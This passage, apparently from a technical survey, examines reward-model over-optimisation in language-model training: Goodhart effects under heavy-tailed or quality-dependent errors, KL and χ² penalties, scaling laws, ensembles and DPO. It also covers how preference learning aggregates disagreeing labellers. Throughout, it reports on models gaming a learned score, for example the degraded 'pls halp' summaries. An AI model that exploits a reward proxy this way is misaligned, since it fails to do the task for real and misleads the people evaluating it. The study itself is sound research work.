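Optimising a learned score can make answers worse even without a favoured feature, if scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 67 per cent chance of being correct, but one that scores 4 has only a 14 per cent chance. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling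 in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but judging by the means and variances, wrong answers may dominate the very highest scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors that are independent of quality can also cause a decline if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like that of personal fortunes, if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like that of heights.

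*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how quality changes as selection gets stricter, for several distributions of independent error. When quality and error are both normal, quality keeps rising. When quality has an upper limit and errors are exponential, quality rises and then levels off. When errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, quality rises and then falls back to the average for unselected answers. In that case, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error, which could have happened to any answer, so the score no longer indicates quality.

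Selecting high-scoring answers can push average quality below that of unselected answers only if the score's errors depend on quality. When errors are independent of quality, a better answer always needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors do depend on quality, the loss can be unlimited, even if errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, the worst answers have the heaviest-tailed errors, so selecting only the very highest scores favours them.

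Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty in RLHF does not always protect quality. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose it raises the frequency of these answers from q to p. The KL divergence is then roughly p × log(p/q). When p is small, even a huge increase in frequency adds little KL divergence, because the formula multiplies p by only the logarithm of the increase.

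The table compares heavy-tailed scores, which exceed t with probability 1/t³, with light-tailed scores, which exceed t with probability e^(−t). Each policy in the table raises the average score by at least 10.

| Rare answers score above | Share of the policy's answers | KL divergence, heavy-tailed scores | KL divergence, light-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

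With heavy tails, making the special answers rarer and more extreme reduces the KL divergence towards zero without lowering the average score. Nearly all the policy's answers are ones the starting model would have given, so average quality barely changes if quality itself is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, since in the theorem quality ends up about the same as before training, not worse.

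If scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Their related theorem about keeping only answers above a cut-off requires error tails that fall faster than any exponential, a condition that normal errors meet but exponential errors don't.

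These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might let quality grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, where a policy can raise its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers. A developer could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score, but a cap causes its own errors where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

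Best-of-n sampling is much less vulnerable, because it can't make any answer more than n times as common as it was. The first policy in the table made its special answers ten million times as common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the best-of-n reward grows no faster than a power of log n.

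Another remedy is to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which depends on the increase in frequency rather than its logarithm. The two heavy-tailed policies in the table have χ² divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that applying this kind of penalty to how often a policy reaches each situation can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

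### Whether real reward models meet the assumptions

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

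Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling would score highly. Llama was extremely unlikely to produce the best string they found. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score, whereas the theorem describes a policy that gains a large amount of score with a small KL divergence.

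The evidence therefore weakly favours light tails. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor tested whether such a fit was stable. A reward model with a limited input length can receive only a finite number of texts, so its scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail. They could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice.

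Independence is the less realistic assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they show that a natural weaker assumption isn't enough. Let quality be normal with variance 1. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for answers with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to middling answers with lucky errors, so however strict the selection, quality doesn't rise above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1.)

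*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality, and analyses a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. Selection then drives quality towards zero, and the decline is faster when the errors have a *lighter* tail. Checking that a reward model's errors have light tails therefore does not rule out a decline in quality.

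Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between errors and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed independent errors would not have caused one. They acknowledge that a better search might instead find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Dependence seems the most likely explanation, because a reward model that overvalues length makes its largest errors on padded answers, which also tend to be worse.

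Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any selection method can do in the worst case, using only the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's answers. They assume neither light tails nor independence. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.1, and the starting model gives the ideal answer 1 per cent of the time. Their bound then allows cases in which every method falls at least 0.25 short of the ideal. They also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, and propose an alternative based on χ² divergence that stops pursuing higher scores before this happens.

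*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that, for a broad class of selection methods, quality inevitably rises and then declines. That can't hold for every kind of error, because when the noise is independent and normal, quality keeps rising as n increases.

### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

More preference data should make a reward model safer to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much further a developer can go. Labellers supply M comparisons, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from the starting model. The possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The gain in average quality then satisfies:

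gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the data. If the data term is smaller, moving further can't help, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew exactly how good those answers were could only pick the best one, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average.

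Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). If p is 1 per cent, the data term is 7.6 and the maximum gain is 3.9σ with 100,000 comparisons, rising to 9.9 and 4.5σ with a million. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the maximum gain by only about 14 per cent. K should also rise by about 2.3 under their rule, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing about ten times as many answers.

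The theorem's proof uses an ideal reward model whose score equals the expected quality of an answer given the data. Optimising that score harder never reduces quality on average, so the theorem does not predict a decline. In the theory, optimisation past log(pM) is useless. The advice to stop there rests on the separate observation that optimising real reward models further can do harm.

The mathematical model also assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer. Reward models are useful because they can score answers that no labeller has seen, so a real reward model could exceed the limit.

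To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then measured the highest quality that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward models, a curve proportional to √log M, plus a constant, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Returns from extra data clearly diminish fast, but this result can't distinguish √log M from log M. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger reward models when the labels had no noise.

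The good fit supports the theory less than it appears to. None of the answers to the new prompts appeared in the comparisons, so under the theory's strict assumptions the reward model could not have helped with them. The experiment also did not test the stopping rule, because it measured the highest quality reached but not the K at which it occurred. It used no human labels or reinforcement learning.

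A developer therefore can't calculate a stopping point from the formula, since p is unknown and real qualities aren't exactly normal. The formula is more useful for adjusting a stopping point found by measurement. If quality peaked at a KL divergence of 6 with 50,000 comparisons, a sensible value to try next with 500,000 would be about 8.3. That figure applies only to the same optimisation method, because PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. The developer would still need fresh human judgements to find where quality peaks. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests a related approach for best-of-n, which checks the highest-scoring answers in a held-out set and caps n if they do badly.

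Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. Their agent is highly capable, knows its environment and pursues the outcome with the highest learned score. They prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences the score must contain for the agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and any particular outcome is achievable in one environment in a million, the score must contain at least about 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so labellers would have to make at least that many comparisons.

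The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about behaviour before optimisation. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the starting policy is no better than a random choice among the relevant answers, so there is little quality to lose by optimising a poor score. Marklund and colleagues assume that doing nothing in particular is far better than pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. That assumption partly holds for text, because a language model's ordinary answers are much better than most possible strings of words. Marklund and colleagues' argument applies more directly to agents that act in the world than to a chatbot choosing between answers it would plausibly have given anyway.

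Marklund and colleagues also assume at first that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. They then allow perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the information required could still be enormous. They prove under a mild condition that, however little information the score may contain, some score and some limited degree of optimisation improve on the starting point, but the proof gives no way to find them.

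## What a single score makes of people who disagree

Two labellers can rank the same answers differently without either making a mistake, for instance because one wants a short reply and the other a thorough one. The mathematics of over-optimisation doesn't account for this, because it treats quality as a single number that the reward model estimates with some error. The reward model gives each answer one score, so fitting it to the labellers' comparisons combines their conflicting preferences according to some rule. That rule can be identified using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

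### The voting rule in the loss function

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons with other answers that it wins.

Suppose 100 labellers rank three answers, with 55 choosing A > B > C and the other 45 choosing B > C > A.

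| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

Labellers prefer answer A to both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has more wins overall because everyone prefers it to C. Minimising the pairwise loss gives scores of about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, but only 45 per cent do. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and the KL penalty has a β of 0.2, the best policy gives B 93 per cent of the time and A 7 per cent.

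Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any one score slightly has no effect on it, which requires each answer's predicted wins to equal its actual wins:

Borda count of y = average over all answers z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Here, comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published this identity in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

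The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. But a real network uses the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model, unlike Borda count, can score one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than 10 per cent of the sample, A scores higher than B. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and extra copies of C would help B even if no labeller changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone must still decide which answers count as similar.

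A routine data-cleaning step can also reverse the result. Some developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, a method known as the Copeland rule, and A comes first.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable, though its critics say this rewards blandness. But developers who use the standard loss adopt this rule whether or not they have considered it.

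### Minorities, strength of preference and reasons

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about other things than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the other material is worth 1 point to every student, while information about the grants is worth 10 points to low-income students and nothing to the rest. If 80 per cent of users are well off, the grant information is worth 2 points on average, twice as much as the alternative. But users comparing the two choose the other material 80 per cent of the time, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

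More data of the same kind would not help. The comparisons would be identical if the grant information were worth only 2 points to low-income students. Its average value would then be 0.4, and the chatbot would be right to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Standard preference learning does recover it when individual departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition reasonably describes careless labelling, but not a minority with a strong need.

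Comparisons also omit the labeller's reason for a choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of this on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the data and tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. The combined data did not record which standard each labeller had applied, so the model trained on it sometimes gave more weight to helpfulness than to harm.

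### Choosing a rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. In their example, 23 voters rank three options: A > B > C (4 voters), A > C > B (4), B > C > A (9), C > A > B (4) and C > B > A (2).

- Borda count elects C, which gets 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20, with two points for a first place and one for a second.
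- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs elects B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest of these results, A's win over B.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to the others, unless it lets one person dictate the result. Borda count takes the other options into account when ranking any two, which is why C could affect the contest between A and B.

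Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that matches the population the system affects. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of labellers, but only if the predictions are accurate for the kinds of people who are rare among the labellers.

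An openly stated rule is easier to manipulate. In the example with 100 labellers, if 36 of the 55 who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B would have 109 wins and A would come first with 110. Hired labellers have little reason to do this, but members of the public who expect the result to affect them might.

### How much average welfare is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, a term from social choice theory. They let each user's utility for an answer range from 0 to 1, and divide the best average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. If it is 2, users could get as little as half the average utility that was achievable.

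The result depends on how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Gölz and colleagues assume that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (utility of x − utility of y)). If each user makes one comparison, even unlimited users can't bring the distortion of any method below:

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

When η is 1, a user choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the minimum distortion is 1.08. When η is 5, she picks it 99 per cent of the time, but the minimum rises to 2.5, so some population would get only about 40 per cent of the achievable benefit. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer an answer. People who always choose the answer they like better do so whether they like it slightly better or much better. When choices are less reliable, a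 stronger preference produces a larger majority.

Even without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion for large η is at least about η, which is roughly twice the minimum possible. When the policy must stay close to the starting model, the distortion grows at least exponentially with η, and for some ways of pairing answers for comparison it has no upper limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the loss in terms of how much weight each source of training data gets. Giving slightly more weight to some sources would raise welfare and giving more to others would lower it, and RLHF ensures only that these effects cancel out on average.

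Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, rather than training the usual kind of reward model. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the resulting model gives each answer some of the time.

These are worst cases, so they don't show which method would serve a particular population better. In the example with 100 labellers, Nash learning always gives A, because A beats both alternatives. If the 55 people who prefer A like B almost as much, and the other 45 strongly dislike A, RLHF's choice of B would benefit people more on average. The theory also covers one prompt at a time, with a fixed list of answers.

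Asking each person for more information could help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. However, Gölz and colleagues prove that the same minimum applies to both RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each user makes. A developer would therefore need a method that takes into account which comparisons came from the same person.

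### Three repairs and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards. On the Anthropic data, the researchers ranked each answer by the score at the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution. One version of the method ranked the harmful reply higher 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The improvement came from this cautious ranking, because the same model ranked the harmful reply higher 32.1 per cent of the time when average scores were used.

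Caution works better for harmful requests than for the Pell Grant example. The grant information is worth nothing to most students, so its lowest score is below that of the other material and the chatbot would still leave it out. Comparisons may also not be enough to determine the distributions. If the model describes each answer by an average and a spread, its predictions depend on the difference between two averages relative to their combined spread, so a large difference with a large spread can produce the same prediction as a small difference with a small spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of each answer's quality, which gives labellers more work.

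Training separate models for different groups avoids some of the compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do something similar with one policy that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, even if those groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The test was small, and the method requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If group membership doesn't predict what people want, the worst case is as bad as before.

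Conitzer and colleagues object that building separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and that the systems might conflict with one another. Some institutions, such as a national government, may also need one system for everybody. Even within a group, people may find several answers acceptable, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce these answers to a single target.

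Personalisation goes further and models each individual's preferences. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a model of their own, so developers typically learn a few common patterns of preference and estimate each user's mixture of them. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing what they already believe.

Predicting each labeller's judgements may also work worst for the people a single score already represents poorly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that such predictions are more accurate for labellers who agree with the others. Having more training labels from a person did not significantly improve the predictions for that person, though the evidence is only correlational. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), current reward models performed poorly at choosing between answers of equal general quality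 when only one met a particular user's needs.

All three repairs assume that labels record real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*. They cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having a stable opinion. Labellers may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would fix this misunderstanding, but a personalised model would preserve it.

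When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of labels therefore matters a great deal, but this result doesn't show that the remaining verdicts were right. The inconsistent labellers' judgements leaned in a particular direction, so removing them also changed whose views were counted.

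### What labellers are for

Whether to remove a labeller who disagrees depends on why the developer asked for her judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labellers may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, like members of a small legislature, which gives developers a reason to follow the labellers' decisions even when the developers disagree with them.

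| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the work | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Only if it lacks relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Usually |
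| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement | Yes |

The 55 to 45 split between A and B means something different in each case. If labellers are an extension of the designers, the designers can decide which answer they want and treat the other as a mistake. If the question is factual, one side is wrong, and it is more likely to be the minority if labellers judge independently and better than chance. A developer studying a community's views should record the split itself, because it is the finding. If the labellers have authority to decide, the developer needs a fair way to settle the matter, such as majority rule or a rule that gives a minority extra protection.

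If the labellers' job is to apply the designers' judgement, it is therefore not aflaw that they are few and unrepresentative. A few well-trained people who think like the designers may do this best. Coyne thinks InstructGPT's labellers had this job, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. Users can still object to a company's researchers deciding how a widely used product behaves, but hiring a more varied group to follow the same instructions would not answer that objection.

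For factual questions, it matters more that labellers know the subject than that they represent the population. Three pharmacists could judge a medication dose better than a thousand randomly chosen people. A varied group of labellers matters when judging whether an answer would cause harm, because people outside a community may not foresee how the answer would affect its members. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of what a community finds offensive, and an unrepresentative one is likely to give a biased estimate, however carefully each labeller works.

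Representation matters most if labellers are supposed to have authority. Nobody elected them, so in Coyne's view their claim to decide for others rests on being a random or representative selection of the public. The company must also agree to accept their decisions. If it hires labellers because they agree with its own staff, or overrules them when it dislikes the outcome, it can't credibly present the result as the public's choice. Coyne warns that such a company may appear to share responsibility for harm while keeping nearly all the control.

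Real projects often mix these roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whether to apply OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain why labellers often disagree.

Coyne recommends separating the questions and collecting judgements on each in a suitable way. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, knowledgeable people could check medical facts, a sample of the community could judge offensiveness, and a representative body could decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. When these judgements conflict, developers would still have to decide how much each one counts. Coyne accepts that his proposal leaves this open, and says that labellers could act on the weighting question too, as an extension of the designers, as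 evidence or as an authority.

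## Experiments that push a reward model too far

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI optimised a language model so hard against a reward model that human readers liked its summaries less. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several versions of a model to summarise Reddit posts. They varied the KL penalty so that some versions stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written.

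"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports that light optimisation against a reward model improved a model's summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their ratings fell as its scores rose. The paper includes samples from a version with a KL divergence of 250, a measure of how far it had moved from the starting model. The two final models had values of 14 and 18. One sample, summarising a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Other samples repeated the same odd phrases and misspellings, and several ended with "pls halp". The samples still gave the rough gist of each post.

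ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. When the researchers used best-of-n sampling to select for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected for their reward models' scores.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Human judgements made that experiment convincing but expensive, and it covered only a few levels of optimisation. To measure the effect in detail, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.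 The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They were smaller than the gold model so that they could not reproduce it exactly, just as a real reward model can't fully reproduce people's preferences.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

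A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes over-optimisation pull it back sooner. Both numbers come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table works through the best-of-n formula with α at 1 and β at 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

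| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero by d = 4, but the peak is broad. Sixteen draws per prompt achieve 90 per cent of the maximum gain, and the gain would disappear only at about 24 million draws. With these coefficients, best-of-n would waste a lot of computation before it did serious harm.

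Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, because it implies an infinite slope there.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because they chose their formulas after trying several. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally sees.

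### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher peaks. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the peak's distance and height. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size and only β changed. Larger proxies therefore helped mainly because they were harder to over-optimise.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one, based on √log M. Their law fitted almost as well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. It also fitted an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the researchers reweighted existing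 answers instead of training a policy.

Policy size affected over-optimisation less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding comes from only two policy sizes.

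At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, so stopping the training early would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. Even if it holds generally, a penalty can still be useful as a way of stopping early, although the developer has to choose its size without knowing where the gold score peaks.

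Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model, as OpenAI did when it ran several rounds of ranking and PPO for ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d among k reward models then adds β × d × log k to the gain. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 3, one reward model gives a gain of 1.35, two give 2.39 and four give 3.43, so the third and fourth models together add as much as the second. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

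### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The five proxy models in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons, but with different random starting values and example orders. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

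They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four proxies give an answer 3 and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give another answer 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But its lowest score is 3, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to 2, so the second answer, which stays at 3.5, ranks higher under the other two methods.

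In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, all three methods raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model with clean labels. With noisy labels, the best improvement was about 75 per cent. The two cautious methods eliminated over-optimisation, but with averaging the gold score still declined when labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. The ensembles therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality suffered, which the penalty alone could not do.

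An ensemble exposes only the errors on which its members differ. Coste and colleagues' five proxies started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, so they could all overrate the same feature. In the title of a later paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". That summarises the evidence better than the near-total success with best-of-n does.

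### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model using preference data alone, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It relies on a property of the policy that maximises reward − β × KL divergence, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. For that policy, the reward of each answer must equal:

β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant

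The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the pairwise loss, which depends only on differences between rewards. A developer can therefore replace the reward model's score in the loss with this expression and train the policy directly.

A small β lets the policy move a long way. A reward difference of 1 between two answers corresponds to a predicted 73 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring one. To produce that difference, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

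Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a small β, most models peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

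IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two rewards, over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC. Larger models also did better. The smallest began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This is compatible with the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' work, because under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy resembles one of their larger proxies.

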